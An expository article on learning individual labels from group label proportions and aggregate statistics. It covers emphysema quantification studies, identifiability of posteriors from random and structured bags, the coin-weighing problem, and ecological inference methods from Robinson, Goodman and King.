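# Learning Individual Labels from Group Proportions and Aggregate Statistics

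## Groups with known class proportions and unlabeled members

Learning from label proportions (LLP) means training a classifier to label individuals using data that come in groups. The data describe each member of a group, but give only the share of the group that belongs to the class of interest, not each member's label. This problem arises when someone counts outcomes without recording whose they are, as with vote totals by district or purchases per advertising campaign, and when labeling a whole takes much less work than labeling its parts.

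Medical imaging has cases of the second kind. Emphysema destroys lung tissue and enlarges the air spaces, and experts grade it by eye on a CT scan. In the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial, two experts gave each lung region one of six scores for the share of diseased tissue: 0%, 1–5%, 6–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%. In *Learning to quantify emphysema extent*, Ørting, Petersen and colleagues (2018) took the upper right region of 1,800 participants and sampled 100 small patches at random from each. They replaced every score with the midpoint of its interval and averaged the two experts' values, so a region with scores of 6–25% and 1–5% got (15.5% + 3%)/2 = 9.25%. Roughly nine of that region's 100 patches should then contain diseased tissue, but nobody marked which ones.

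In the vocabulary of the field, a patch is an *instance*: one example, described by features x, whose label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) the training data leave out. The region is a *bag*, a group of k instances, here with k = 100. The *label proportion* of a bag is

α = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ)/k,

and with more than two classes α becomes a vector with one share per class. A training set of m bags therefore contains mk instances with visible features and only m pieces of information about their labels. The bags matter only during training. Afterwards the classifier has to handle one new instance at a time, with no group around it and no proportion to lean on.

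A model can estimate group proportions accurately without labeling individual members reliably, as the lung data show. The best methods that Ørting and colleagues tried reached an intraclass correlation of about 0.9 with the experts' extent estimates (1 would be perfect agreement). They had no patch labels to test against, so they checked stability instead, training each method on three separate sets of 400 regions and comparing the resulting models on the same 60,000 test patches. For the most stable method, two of the models put a region in the same one of the six categories 89% of the time, but when one model called a patch diseased, another agreed only 56% of the time.

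Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning from Label Proportions for Emphysema Quantification*, learned more from the same trial's data. Their neural network computes a probability of disease at every location in the region and averages these into one proportion. Training compares that average with the expert's interval and, in regions scored 0%, also penalizes the network for any probability of disease at single locations. Individual locations in diseased regions had no labels, but the resulting map still distinguished emphysema next to the lung's outer surface from the kind that can occur anywhere, about as well as one expert could predict the other's answer. This tests the pattern across a whole region, which is easier than getting each patch right, but it is evidence that a model can learn something about where the positives are from proportions.

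### Posterior, loss and regret

Two patches can have the same features and different labels, so a classifier can at best learn the probability of each label given the features. The *posterior* η(x) is the probability that an instance with features x is positive. Its average over the population is the *base rate* p, the overall share of positives. Labeling an instance positive when η(x) exceeds 1/2, and negative otherwise, makes the fewest possible mistakes on average.

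A *loss* puts a number on how bad one prediction is, and the *risk* L(h) of a model h is its expected loss on a new instance drawn from the population. Two losses recur in this literature. The square loss is (y − h(x))². The cross-entropy loss is −log h(x) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − h(x)) when it is 0. Both have the property that the posterior minimizes the risk, which for the square loss takes one line to check. Fix an x, write η for its posterior and h for the model's output. The label is 1 with probability η, so the expected loss is

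η(1 − h)² + (1 − η)h² = (h − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term does not depend on h, and the first is zero exactly when h = η. If η = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.21 at h = 0.3 and 0.30 at h = 0. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to h is (h − η)/(h(1 − h)), which is negative below η and positive above it, so the minimum is also at h = η. The same holds for any number of classes.

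In LLP, if each label depends only on its own instance's features, the expected proportion of a bag is the average of the posterior η over its members. An observed proportion is therefore a noisy measurement of an average of the same function that a low-risk model has to approximate.

In practice, a learning algorithm searches within a class H of models, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of one neural network. The *regret* of a learned model is its risk minus the smallest risk of any model in H. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, take small regret on individual examples as the goal of LLP, and most of the theory uses the same goal or a similar one. In the *realizable case*, where η itself belongs to H, regret under the square loss equals the average of (h(x) − η(x))², the squared distance from the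 truth. Outside the realizable case, a model can have small regret and still be far from η. For example, if H contains only constant functions, the best one outputs p for everybody, so it has zero regret but can't tell one person from another.

### What one proportion leaves open

A bag of four instances with α = 1/4 has one positive, so four of the sixteen possible labelings fit. For a bag of 20 with α = 1/2, 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible labelings fit, so the proportion removes about 2.5 of the original 20 bits of uncertainty. Nine positives among 100 lung patches can be arranged in about 1.9 trillion ways.

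The class proportion matters as well as the bag size. A bag with α = 0 or α = 1 has only one possible labeling, however large it is, so it is ordinary labeled data. The lung trial had many such bags, since about three quarters of the scores in the upper right region were 0%. If the experts were right, every patch from a region that both scored 0% has a known label.

In mixed bags, inferring which instances are positive requires the features. Suppose the four instances have posterior probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of being positive, and that the labels are independent given the features. The labeling in which only the first instance is positive has probability 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.5103. Each of the other three labelings with one positive has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.0243. The four probabilities sum to 0.5832, which is the probability that α = 1/4. Knowing the proportion therefore raises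 the first instance's chance of being positive from 70% to 0.5103/0.5832 = 87.5%.

This calculation requires η, which is what training is supposed to find. A single bag cannot resolve this circularity, but many bags sometimes can, because instances with similar features appear in different bags alongside different instances, and one function η has to fit all the proportions at once.

### Random bags and structured bags

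How much a learner can gain from many bags depends on how they were filled. The simplest assumption, and the usual one in the theory, is *random bags*, where instance-label pairs are drawn independently from one population and grouped without regard to their features. Every random bag has the same expected proportion p, and the actual proportions vary around it with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/k), where k is the bag size. For p = 1/2, that is 0.11 at k = 20 and 0.05 at k = 100. As k grows, the differences between the bags' proportions shrink towards zero.

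*Structured bags* are those whose membership depends on features or origin. The lung regions are an example, since all 100 patches in a region come from one person and the scores run from 0% to above 75%. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites polling regions, whose voters resemble one another, and advertising systems that group people by preset categories. In its experiments, methods that rely on random bags did worse when the bags were structured.

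Their own assumption is weaker. The bags can be formed from the features in any way, but given the features, the labels must be independent, and each must depend only on its own instance. A district can therefore be full of people with similar incomes and similar politics, but the assumption rules out a local scandal that moves the whole district's vote unless some recorded feature reflects it. Two people with identical records must have the same chance of being positive wherever they live, and real districts may well violate this condition.

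### Neighboring problems

Several other learning problems start from incomplete labels. A bag of four members with true labels 0, 0, 1, 0 is enough to distinguish them.

| Problem | What the training data contain for this bag | Labelings that fit | What the trained model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | The label of a new instance |
| Semi-supervised learning | A few labels, say only the first | 8 | The label of a new instance |
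| Learning from label proportions | α = 1/4 | 4 | The label of a new instance |
| Learning from the majority label | "Mostly negative" | 5 | The label of a new instance |
| Multiple-instance learning | "At least one positive" | 15 | Usually the label of a new bag |
| Quantification | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | The proportion in a new bag |

In multiple-instance learning, the setting closest to LLP, a bag's label is the maximum of its instance labels rather than their mean, so a bag with one positive gets the same label as a bag of all positives. The two emphysema studies had different results on whether training on proportions works better than training on presence alone. Ørting and colleagues trained four methods on presence and five on extent. The best presence method matched the experts' six categories 79% of the time and the best extent method 78%, while the experts matched each other 83% of the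 time, so the extent scores did not improve agreement. Bortsova and colleagues trained the same network both ways. With 700 training subjects, it separated neighboring grades of emphysema with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.79 using presence labels and 0.86 using proportions.

Two differences may explain this. The first study used fixed, hand-designed image features, while the second let the network learn its own, so richer labels could also shape the features. But the network with proportions also started from the presence-trained network and trained for 75 more passes, so some of its lead could come from the longer training. The proportions were noisy in both studies. The experts agreed with each other only about half the time on the five categories above 0%, and Bortsova and colleagues lowered several of the official interval boundaries (from about 25%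 to 16.5% in one case) because their network's estimates were consistently lower than the experts' in heavily diseased regions. An α from human judgment is an estimate, possibly a biased one, but much of the theory treats it as exact.

In learning from the majority label, each bag is labeled only with its most common class, such as the dominant cancer subtype in a tissue image. Kaito, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Majority Label*, found that classifiers trained this way label single instances better when the majority class makes up a large part of each bag. This fits the counting above, because a bag that is nearly all one class comes close to having a label for each member.

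Quantification is the reverse of LLP, which learns individual labels from group proportions. Its training data have individual labels, and its output is the share of positives in a new, unlabeled group. It is a separate problem because the obvious method, classifying everyone and counting, is usually inaccurate. A classifier that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives will report 18% positives in a group where the true share is 10%. The emphysema studies combine elements of both, since they train on proportions and their clinical purpose is to estimate the proportion in the next patient's scan.

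### Origins

Training on aggregate labels goes back at least to McGrogan, Bishop and Tarassenko (1999), *Neural network training using multi-channel data with aggregate labelling*, which used multi-channel recordings without a separate label for each channel. The problem in its present form comes from Kück and de Freitas (2012), *Learning about individuals from group statistics*, first presented in 2005. They described it as a more informative version of multiple-instance learning and treated each reported proportion as an uncertain measurement of the true one, with a parameter for how far to trust it. Their method samples the hidden labels and the model together, and it does not scale to large datasets. Musicant, Christensen and Olson (2007), in *Supervised Learning by Training on Aggregate Outputs*, reached the same problem from mass-spectrometry data and adapted several standard algorithms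 to it. They noted that it would also arise when data are aggregated to protect privacy. Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, extended a shorter 2008 paper and gave the first widely used estimator with convergence guarantees. It works by recovering an average called the mean operator. In one of their examples, a spam folder is almost all spam and an inbox is one-tenth spam, so there is no pure sample of legitimate mail. Stolpe and Morik (2011) added an industrial case, a steel mill that has sensor readings for single bars but knows the number of defects only per batch, because nobody can mark and track the bars. Interest grew again after about 2019. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trace much of the revival to privacy, because Apple and Google had begun building systems that report purchases to advertisers only in aggregate.

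## When proportions determine the individual labels

Label proportions can determine the hidden labels of instances in the training bags, or the posterior η(x), which a classifier needs for new instances. Data *identify* a quantity if they are compatible with only one value of it. Proportions can identify the posterior even when they cannot identify any individual training label, and most of LLP depends on this.

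### Bags as equations

Multiplying a bag's label proportion α by its size k gives its number of positives, kα = y₁ + … + yₖ, so each bag is one linear equation in the unknown labels. Take three instances a, b and c in the bags {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}, with proportions 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The sums are 1, 1 and 2. Adding the two sums that include a and subtracting the third leaves twice a's label, so a's label is (1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1. The same steps give 0 for b and 1 for c. This method works for any values of the sums, even though no bag contains just one instance.

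When bags are disjoint, the proportions determine the individual labels only in pure bags, where α = 0 or α = 1, because no two equations share an unknown. Ten disjoint bags of four with one positive each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 labelings, and an eleventh such bag multiplies that number by four.

Overlapping bags do not always determine the individual labels. If four instances form the bags {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d} and {d,a}, and every bag has a sum of 1, the positives may be a and c or b and d. A sum of 0 or 2 in any bag would fix both of its labels, and the rest would follow by subtraction, so whether these bags determine the labels depends on what the labels are.

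Because each label is either 0 or 1, fewer equations than unknowns can be enough to determine every label. Adding a fourth instance d to each of the three pairs from the first example gives the bags {a,b,d}, {b,c,d} and {a,c,d}, whose three sums determine all four labels. If we write a for a's label, and so on, the sums add up to 2(a + b + c) + 3d, which is odd exactly when d is positive. Subtracting d from each sum then leaves the sums for the original three pairs, which determine a, b and c.

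Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem. Some of n coins are counterfeit, all with the same wrong weight, and a spring scale shows how many counterfeits are in any set of coins. The problem is to find the fewest weighings, chosen in advance, that always identify every counterfeit. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) gives the exact minimum for one to five coins as 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and states that the minimum is about 2n/log₂ n for large n. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that no plan can use fewer. Their own plan needed about 3.17n/log₂ n, according to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012). Bernt Lindström gave an explicit construction that needs only about 2n/log₂ n, and David Cantor and William Mills did so independently. Lindström's construction determines j·2ʲ⁻¹ labels from 2ʲ − 1 sums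 for any whole number j. With j = 10, 1,023 sums determine 5,120 labels.

The lower bound on the number of sums comes from counting bits. If all labelings are equally likely, n labels hold n bits. A sum of up to n labels has at most n + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, and at least n/log₂(n + 1) sums are necessary. Galvin's *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) describes this argument as possibly the first use of information theory on a combinatorial problem. The bound is too low by a factor of two because most of the possible values almost never occur. For example, the number of positives among a million fair coin flips is nearly always within 2,000 of 500,000, so it carries about 11 bits rather than 20. A sum of n labels carries about ½ log₂ n bits, which doubles the number of sums needed.

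The result is hard to use on real data for two reasons. Somebody has to choose overlapping bags that make the labels recoverable, and a publisher who wants to keep the labels private has good reason not to. The totals must also be exact. Suppose a, b and c are positive and d is negative, so that all three sums in the parity example are 2. If somebody miscounts {a,b,d} as 1, the total becomes odd, and we would infer that d is positive and that a and b are negative. Three of the four labels would be wrong, but the sums would still fit a valid set of labels, so they wouldn't reveal the error.

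### Why random bags identify the posterior

Random bags usually do not overlap, so they leave the labels of every mixed bag open forever. They nevertheless determine η. Pick one member of a bag, with features x, and split the number of positives into that member's label and everyone else's. The expected value of the member's own label is η(x). The other k − 1 members came from the population without regard to x, so each of their labels has the expected value p. Therefore

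E[kα | x] = η(x) + (k − 1)p,

and the quantity

ỹ = kα − (k − 1)p

has the expected value η(x), exactly as the true label does. In this sense ỹ is an unbiased stand-in for the label of any member of the bag. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, write it as k(α − p) + p and use it to estimate the loss of any model from bags alone.

The stand-in matches the label only on average. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, every member of a bag gets −0.9 if the bag has no positives, 0.1 if it has one and 3.1 if it has four. Suppose half the population is type A, with η = 0.8, and half is type B, with η = 0.2, so p = 0.5. In random bags of 1,000, a type A instance's bag contains 0.8 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.3 positives on average, and a type B instance's bag contains 499.7. The difference is 0.6, the same as between the two posteriors, because the other 999 members add 499.5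 on average in both cases.

With enough bags, anybody can average ỹ over all instances of a given kind and get the average of η for that kind. So random bags of any size identify η, without any assumption about the form of the classifier. The amount of data that this takes grows with k, since the bagmates' labels are noise, and the theory of sample complexity measures that cost. The derivation rests on these premises:

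- The expected label of a bagmate is p whatever x is. Suppose that type A and type B instances never share a bag, and that k = 10. Bags of type A then hold 8 positives on average, and the stand-in averages 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 instead of 0.8.
- The base rate p is available. The average of α over many bags converges to it, but an error in p counts k − 1 times. At k = 100, an error of 0.01 moves every stand-in by 0.99.
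- The proportions are exact, or their errors average out to the same value for every x. A constant error of 0.02 does little harm if p comes from the same proportions, because the two shifts almost cancel. But if the error occurs only in bags with a certain kind of instance, it can move that kind's stand-in by up to 2 at k = 100.
- New instances have the same posterior as the training instances, and they are of kinds that occur in training. About other kinds the bags contain no information.

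### Structured bags and the pair that never separates

Real bags often violate the first of these premises. Ma and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which restricts the labels but not the grouping. Under this assumption alone, the expected number of positives in a bag is the sum of η over its members. Each kind of bag that occurs still gives one equation, but the unknowns are now the values of η instead of the labels.

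There is a simple test for whether these equations have one solution. Let η′ be another candidate that gives every bag the same expected total as η, and let Δ = η′ − η. Then Δ sums to zero over every bag that occurs. In a school where each bag is a class with one teacher and 29 pupils, such a Δ exists: add 0.29 to the posterior of every teacher and subtract 0.01 from that of every pupil, and no expected total changes. In random bags none exists. Squaring the sum of Δ over a bag and averaging gives

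0 = k E[Δ²] + k(k − 1)(E[Δ])²,

and since neither term can be negative, Δ must be zero for practically every x. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, use this argument to prove that averages of real-valued targets identify the function behind them. The second term has this form only because the members of a bag are independent draws. In the school, teachers and pupils always come together, and the cross terms are negative and cancel the squares.

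In the smallest hard case, every bag contains the same pair {a,b}, where a and b are two fixed sets of features, and only the labels vary. Suppose that 18% of the bags have a proportion of positives equal to 1, 74% have 1/2 and 8% have 0. The average number of positives per bag is 2 × 0.18 + 0.74 = 1.1, so η(a) + η(b) = 1.1. This equation alone allows any value of η(a) from 0.1 to 1. Researchers on voting behavior compute ranges of this kind from district totals.

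The full distribution of α holds more. Both labels are positive with probability η(a)η(b), because they are independent given the features, so the product is 0.18. Two numbers with sum 1.1 and product 0.18 are the solutions of

t² − 1.1t + 0.18 = 0,

which are 0.9 and 0.2. The proportions therefore give both posteriors exactly, but they are symmetric in a and b, so they cannot show which value belongs to which instance. One assignment leads to a classifier that is right for (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 85% of instances, and the other to one that is right for 15%. No amount of further data of this kind helps.

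Likewise, if a larger bag always has the same k members, the distribution of its proportion determines the k values of η but not which member has which value. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their training method, which matches several moments of the label counts, not just the average. If the model class contains the true posterior, any model that minimizes their objective agrees with the true posterior on those moments in almost every bag. They add that this does not guarantee the classifier itself approaches the true posterior. No such guarantee is possible for the fixed pair, because the swapped classifier matches every moment.

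The product, unlike the sum, also depends on the labels being independent. Suppose that exactly one of a and b is positive in every bag and that a fair coin decides which. Both posteriors are 0.5. But α is always 1/2, so the sum is 1, the product appears to be 0, and the equation gives posteriors of 1 and 0. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that one of the two is always positive and the other never, when neither label can be predicted.

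### What breaks the tie

Adding one kind of overlapping bag can be enough to match the posteriors to the instances. Suppose that some bags are {a,c}, where c is a third instance, and that their proportions give the values 0.9 and 0.6. Both pairs of values include 0.9, so a has posterior 0.9, b has 0.2 and c has 0.6. This fails if b and c have the same posterior, because both pairs then contain the same two values. Adding {b,c} bags as well removes this exception and the need for the product, because three pairwise sums determine three posteriors just as they determined three labels.

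A bag {a,a}, whose two instances have the same features, is better still, because its average proportion is η(a). If half the population is a and half is b, a quarter of random pairs are {a,a}, which also helps explain why random bags work. Even if only one bag in a thousand is {a,a}, the data identify both η(a) and η(b), though estimating them takes far more bags.

The other remedy is to assume more about η. If a is a 30-year-old and b a 60-year-old, and the chance of being positive is known to rise with age, then the lower posterior, 0.2, belongs to a. A logistic model with a slope and an intercept can fit the pair equally well with a rising or a falling curve, so it does not determine which posterior belongs to whom. Removing the intercept can resolve this. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), let η(x) = σ(wx) with one unknown weight w, and let a and b have the features 1 and 2. For w = 1 the posteriors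 are 0.73 and 0.88. To swap them, the model would need σ(w) = 0.88, so w = 2, but then b would get σ(4) = 0.98 instead of 0.73. In this class the sum of the posteriors alone determines w, because both posteriors rise with w.

Under such an assumption, once w is known, the model gives a posterior for every x, including kinds that never appeared in any bag. This is justified only in the realizable case, where some w describes the true η. Otherwise the method still returns some w, and the pair {a,b} is only a limited check on it. An overlapping bag is better evidence than the order that a model class imposes, because that order comes from the person who chose the class rather than from observation.

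### Other kinds of aggregate

Proportions are one of many ways to summarize a group's labels. Zhang and colleagues treat these summaries together, using a function T that turns a group's hidden targets into one observation, such as their mean, their maximum, or whether two of them are equal. They assume that the observation depends on the features only through the targets and that, as above, the targets are independent given the features. The likelihood of an observation is then the total probability of all the labelings that produce it, and the method picks the model parameters W that make the observations most likely.

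Different parameters can give the same likelihood, so the usual notion of consistency is too strict here. The paper replaces it with consistency *up to an equivalence relation*. Two parameters are equivalent if they have the same expected log-likelihood, and the estimator is consistent in this weaker sense if its distance to the set of parameters equivalent to the true one shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. For the fixed pair, that set consists of the true posterior and the swapped one (if the model class contains both).

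The proof requires four technical conditions. The parameter space must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The log-likelihood must not drop suddenly in the limit as the parameters approach a point, and its largest value in any small neighborhood must have a finite expectation. The fitted parameters must also come close to maximizing the likelihood on the sample, which neural network training does not guarantee. Under these conditions, one still has to work out the equivalent parameters for each kind of observation. Zhang and colleagues did this for four kinds, with the following results.

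| Observation for each group | Group size | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of real-valued targets | 2 or more | Nothing |
| Which of two real-valued targets is larger | 2 | A constant added to every prediction |
| Whether two instances share a class | 2 | At least which class is which |
| Whether the first instance is more similar in class to the second than to the third | 3 | At least which class is which |

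The first two rows assume normally distributed noise of equal size for every instance. The words "at least" are necessary in the other rows, as the paper shows with a three-class example. If every instance has class probabilities 1/3 − w, 1/3 and 1/3 + w, the comparison in the last row is positive with probability 2/9 for every w, so the data contain no information about w.

The experiments on means support the first row under favorable conditions. The researchers drew groups of four at random from six standard regression datasets and gave the learner only each group's mean target. On data from a power plant, boosted decision trees reached a mean squared error of 12.8, against 11.8 when trained on individual targets and 170 for a baseline that assigned the group's mean to every member. On concrete strength, the corresponding errors were 31.8, 24.8 and 172. Because the groups were random,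 these results do not carry over to structured bags, and the paper warns that its theory may fail when groups contain similar instances. The two stated assumptions are not enough even for the first row, because the fixed pair satisfies both and its averages still do not determine the posteriors. The proof also needs the instances in a group to be drawn independently.

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*, start from the same two assumptions and derive an exact expression for the classification risk that holds for any loss, any group size and any kind of aggregate. For each instance, the expression adds up the losses under every possible label, weighting each loss by the probability of that label given the features of the whole group and the aggregate. If a member has an 87.5% chance of being positive once the proportion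 is known, its loss as a positive gets weight 0.875 and its loss as a negative gets weight 0.125.

The method is circular because computing these weights requires η. In practice, the weights are computed from the classifier's current estimate of η, and training on the weighted loss produces the next estimate. The paper shows that with the cross-entropy loss, this alternation maximizes the same likelihood that Zhang and colleagues maximize directly. For label proportions, the two methods perform almost alike, with accuracies of 70.8% and 70.6% on random bags of six images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The stand-in label kα − (k − 1)p avoids the circularity because it requires only p, but it is valid only for random bags.

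An unbiased risk therefore does not make η identifiable. Wei and colleagues accept this for pairwise comparisons, acknowledging that training does not determine which learned class is which. With proportions, the circularity can keep a classifier at the wrong values. Suppose that, for the fixed pair, it starts with the values swapped, 0.2 for a and 0.9 for b. In the 74% of bags with α = 1/2, it then puts a weight of 0.02/0.74 = 2.7% on a being the positive one. Both instances are positive in another 18% of bags, so the average weight for a is 0.18 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.20. Training therefore returns 0.2 for a in the next round and every later one.

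## Inferring individual behavior from group totals

Social scientists worked on a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did, usually with less data. Election offices report how many votes each candidate got in a precinct, and the census reports how many residents are Black and how many are white, but no official count shows how many Black residents voted for each candidate. *Ecological inference* means using such totals to estimate how different kinds of people behaved. "Ecological" refers to the areas that supply the data, such as precincts, counties or hospital wards.

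### Robinson's correlations

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used 1930 US census data to compute the same two correlations across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
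| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Among people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black residents and 2.7% of white residents were illiterate. The race correlation therefore has the right sign at every level, but the figure for divisions is more than four times the figure for individuals. The area correlations for nativity have the wrong sign, since 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that his −0.526 should be −0.46, which still has the wrong sign.

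The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship found across areas also holds across the people in them. Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, but he did not use the phrase, which appeared later in the 1950s.

Two invented towns of 100 people are enough to reproduce the change of sign.

| | Foreign-born | Of these, illiterate | Native-born | Of these, illiterate | Illiterate overall |
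|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 24 (30%) | 32% |
| Town B | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 18% |
| Both | 60 | 20 (33%) | 140 | 30 (21%) | 25% |

The foreign-born are more often illiterate in each town and overall, and the correlation across individuals is +0.13. But the town with more foreign-born residents has less illiteracy, so the correlation between the towns' percentages is −1. Over all 200 people, the covariance between being foreign-born and being illiterate is 0.025, which is the sum of 0.032 from differences within the towns and −0.007 from differences between them. The town percentages reflect only the second part. Robinson wrote the same split as an equation between correlations and used it to explain why correlations between area percentages tend to grow as areas merge. People in a larger area are less alike, which changes the weights in the equation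 and makes the correlation larger.

### One precinct and its bounds

Take a precinct with 1,000 adults, of whom 60% are Black and 70% voted, in a state that does not record voters' race.

| | Voted | Did not vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ? | ? | 600 |
| White | ? | ? | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Any one of the four unknown cells would determine the others. If 400 Black residents voted, then 300 white residents did, and 200 Black and 100 white residents stayed home. In the notation of the earlier sections, the precinct is a bag with k = 1,000 and α = 0.7. Write s for the Black share of the precinct, b for turnout among its Black residents and w for turnout among its white residents. Then

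α = s·b + (1 − s)·w,

which here is 0.7 = 0.6b + 0.4w.

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that this equation limits b, because w cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. If every white resident voted, the other 300 voters were Black, which is 50% of 600. If every Black resident voted, only 100 white residents did. Black turnout therefore lies between 50% and 100%, and white turnout between 25% and 100%. In general,

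max(0, (α − (1 − s))/s) ≤ b ≤ min(1, α/s).

These bounds assume only that the totals are correct, but they are often too wide to answer the question of interest. Here, either group may have voted at the higher rate.

*Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service, so at least 6,073 domestic workers were white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women therefore worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women, the same totals allow any share from 0% to 100%. The bounds tend to be narrow for a group that makes up most of an area and wide for a small group, which is often the one an analyst wants to study.

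Totals for smaller areas can narrow the range. If we knew only that the two towns together had 60 foreign-born and 50 illiterate residents, the illiteracy rate of the foreign-born could be as high as 50/60 = 83%. With each town's totals, we know that at most 20 foreign-born residents of A and 18 of B can be illiterate, so the maximum falls to 38/60 = 63%. But adding more precincts of the same kind does not help, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns.

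Philip Cross and Charles Manski worked out in 2002 everything that such totals imply, for any number of groups and for outcomes that need not be yes or no. The possible answers for an area form a convex set. Each ordering of the groups gives a corner of this set, found by assigning the highest outcomes to the first group until all its members have one, then doing the same for each following group. Suppose groups of 50%, 30% and 20% live in a precinct with 40% turnout. Starting from the largest group gives them turnouts of 80%, 0% and 0%, and starting from the smallest gives 0%, 67% and 100%. The possible answers are exactly the weighted averages of all the corners, so reporting a single number for each group requires an added assumption. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, observe that in practice the ranges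 for different groups almost always overlap.

### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman set out in 1953 the assumption that makes a single number possible. The precinct equation can also take the form

α = w + (b − w)·s.

The *constancy assumption* is that b and w are the same in every precinct. A plot of α against s is then a straight line, whose height is white turnout at s = 0 and Black turnout at s = 1. The regression also works if b and w vary between precincts, as long as the variation is unrelated to s and to the size of the precinct. Goodman wrote that the method could support conclusions about individuals only "in very special circumstances".

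The two towns violate the assumption, because illiteracy in both groups is lower where more foreign-born people live. The line through the towns' overall illiteracy rates falls from 32% at s = 0.2 to 18% at s = 0.4. Extending it to s = 0 and s = 1 gives an illiteracy rate of 46% for the native-born and −24% for the foreign-born, whose true rates are 21% and 33%. The negative rate is obviously impossible, and so is the 46%, since the town totals allow at most 36% for the native-born.

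Real data can mislead without such a warning. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots county results from the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 presidential run. Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents in South Carolina, but better in such counties in North Carolina, so the North Carolina line suggests that Black residents were more likely than others to vote for him. A contemporary survey found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had chosen him. White support for Wallace in North Carolina was higher in areas with more Black residents, so w rose with s.

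### King's model and its critics

Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* combined regression with the bounds. In a square with b on one axis and w on the other, each precinct's equation is a straight line, and the precinct's true pair lies somewhere on it. King assumed that the pairs of all precincts come from one bivariate normal distribution, cut off at the edges of the square. The analyst estimates the center, spread and correlation of this distribution from all precincts together, restricts it to each precinct's line, and takes the mean there as that precinct's estimate. These estimates always fall within the bounds, and their weighted average is the estimate for the whole region.

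David Freedman and three co-authors reviewed the book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1998. They reported that, on test data with known answers, King's estimates were far from the truth, his diagnostics were unreliable, and ordinary regression gave similar results. They got better results with the *neighborhood model*, which assumes that everyone in a precinct behaves alike regardless of group, so that b = w = α.

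Wendy Cho's *If the Assumption Fits*, also from 1998, illustrates the cause with an example of six precincts. In three Democratic-leaning precincts, 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters choose Clinton. In three Republican-leaning precincts, 50% of minority voters and 30% of majority voters do. The Democratic-leaning precincts have more minority voters.

| Estimated vote for Clinton | Minority voters | Majority voters |
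|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62% | 43% |
| Goodman's regression | 90% | 20% |
| King's model | 77% | 30% |
| Neighborhood model | 54% | 49% |

Cho gives the first three rows, and the fourth follows from her totals. The neighborhood model is closest here, but it underestimates the difference between the groups, while regression and King's model overestimate it. The bounds allow minority support from 20% to 95% and majority support from 14% to 78%, so they rule out none of the three pairs of estimates. If the analyst knows which way each precinct leans and fits a separate line to each kind of precinct, regression recovers the true values exactly, because b and w are constant within each kind.

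Cho also repeated King's simulations. Wrong assumptions about the shape of the distribution, or about independence between neighboring precincts, did little harm by themselves. When the groups' rates were correlated with their shares, both King's method and regression failed. Over 250 simulated datasets, King's estimate for one group was on average 25 standard errors from the truth, compared with 18.8 for regression. His method therefore overstated its precision even more than regression did.

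King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, welcomed the review by Freedman and his co-authors as scholarly but objected that it misrepresented matters. His main defense of the method was that informative bounds limit the error however badly the other assumptions fail. In *Isolating Spatial Autocorrelation, Aggregation Bias, and Distributional Violations in Ecological Inference* (2002), a reply to a later article by Luc Anselin and Cho, he argued that leaving out the bounds invalidated all their simulation results. His defense is sound where the bounds are narrow, but in the six precincts the range for minority voters is 75 points wide, so the bounds offer little protection.

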